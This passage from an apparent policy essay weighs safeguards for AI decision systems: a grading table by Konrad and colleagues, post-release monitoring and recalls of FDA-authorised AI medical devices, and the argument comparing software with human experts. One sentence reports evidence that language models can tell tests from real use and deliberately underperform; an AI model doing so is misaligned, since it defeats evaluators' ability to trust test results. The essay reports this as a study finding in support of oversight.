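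Konrad and colleagues don't specify how to convert the letter grades into the binary values the formula uses. If only H counts as 1, medicine and credit each fail three conditions and employment fails five. If M counts too, medicine and credit fail only on monitoring, and employment fails only on revocation. Taking each field's lowest grade instead gives L for all three, and for the other two fields in the full table, autonomous systems and criminal justice. The rule is therefore not useful for ranking these fields, but it does show what each should repair first.

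Konrad and colleagues call the table illustrative and say that it doesn't measure anything or determine legal compliance. It grades the rules of a field, so it can't show that a particular hospital or lender falls short. An H shows only that a safeguard exists, whether or not it works. Medicine gets an H for verification partly because the FDA asks whether doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, but doctors in experiments often accepted wrong advice. Credit gets an H for contestability, but a lender can lawfully send a notice that omits the factor most worth correcting. The M for employment also seems too high, since Local Law 144 gives a rejected applicant no right of appeal.

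This approach requires explanations as well as outcome checks, because its contestability condition requires reasons. The explanations are for affected people to use, while the verifiers check whether the system works. For decisions with no plausible verifier, Konrad and colleagues would forbid autonomous use but still allow AI to advise a named, accountable person. That person would have to catch errors, which may be difficult when nobody can verify the decision.

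### Medical devices after release

Konrad and colleagues base medicine's low grade for monitoring on a 2024 review of 692 AI devices authorized by the FDA. Only 62 (9.0%) had documents describing a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. Some manufacturers may have monitored devices without mentioning it in those documents, so the figure reflects disclosure as well as practice.

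Recalls offer more recent but indirect evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorization. They recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Much of this difference may have other causes, such as whether the device includes hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of those that were software alone. After adjusting for such factors, the researchers estimated that one typical device with no reported problems had a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

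A low recall rate doesn't show that devices work well, because somebody has to notice a failure before anyone recalls the product. The researchers found no problem reports in either the US or the European data for 826 of the 903 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered devices cleared up to July 2023, found reported adverse events for 5.2% of devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. Software that misses one tumour in twenty may generate fewer reports than a leaking pump, since the doctor who relied on it may never learn of the mistake.

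In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that asked for views on monitoring them after release, and it received hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

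On December 3, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In August, it had expanded its problem-reporting network to capture and investigate AI errors. In November, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices after release, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Its president, Marcus Schabacker, also urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. A hospital that settled both would partly meet the monitoring and revocation conditions, whatever the FDA decides to require.

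### The comparison with human experts

Supporters of outcome checks often point out that society already trusts experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon gets her licence by passing examinations and practising under supervision, without having to explain how her own mind works, and she can be sued for malpractice or lose her licence. In 2019 Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued that demanding more transparency from software than from people may be a double standard. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, Zerilli and colleagues note that people are often wrong about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. Blackman and Veerapen add that patients already consent to treatment for illnesses with no known cause.

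The comparison with people is a good argument against banning every system that can't explain its decisions, but a weaker one for asking no more of software than of people. An auditor can rerun a model on Dana's file with one fact changed. Nobody can do that with a loan officer's memory, so this evidence is much easier to get from software.

Examinations are also less informative about AI systems than about surgeons. A surgeon who passes a hard test can usually do easier tasks in the same field, but an AI system's abilities can change abruptly between similar tasks. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which consultants using AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond the AI's abilities. They also cite evidence that language models can often distinguish a test from real use and can deliberately underperform. Surgeons also know when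 they are being examined, but their colleagues see their everyday work.

Scale makes mistakes more serious. If a doctor sees 2,000 patients a year and has a blind spot that affects 1% of them, she makes 20 mistakes. Software with the same blind spot makes 20,000 if it advises on two million patients. The software's mistakes are easier to detect if someone collects the outcomes, and one correction can reach every hospital at once. But updating the software to correct it can weaken the existing evidence for the system. If the vendor replaces the model after a hospital has checked a random sample of cases, the hospital has to repeat the check or find evidence that the new version behaves like the old one.

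Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and the same credit file, all five will refuse one in ten. Dana could apply to four more lenders and be refused each time because of the same stranger's missed payment. Even different models may share mistakes, as the language models in the TRUST experiment seemed to.
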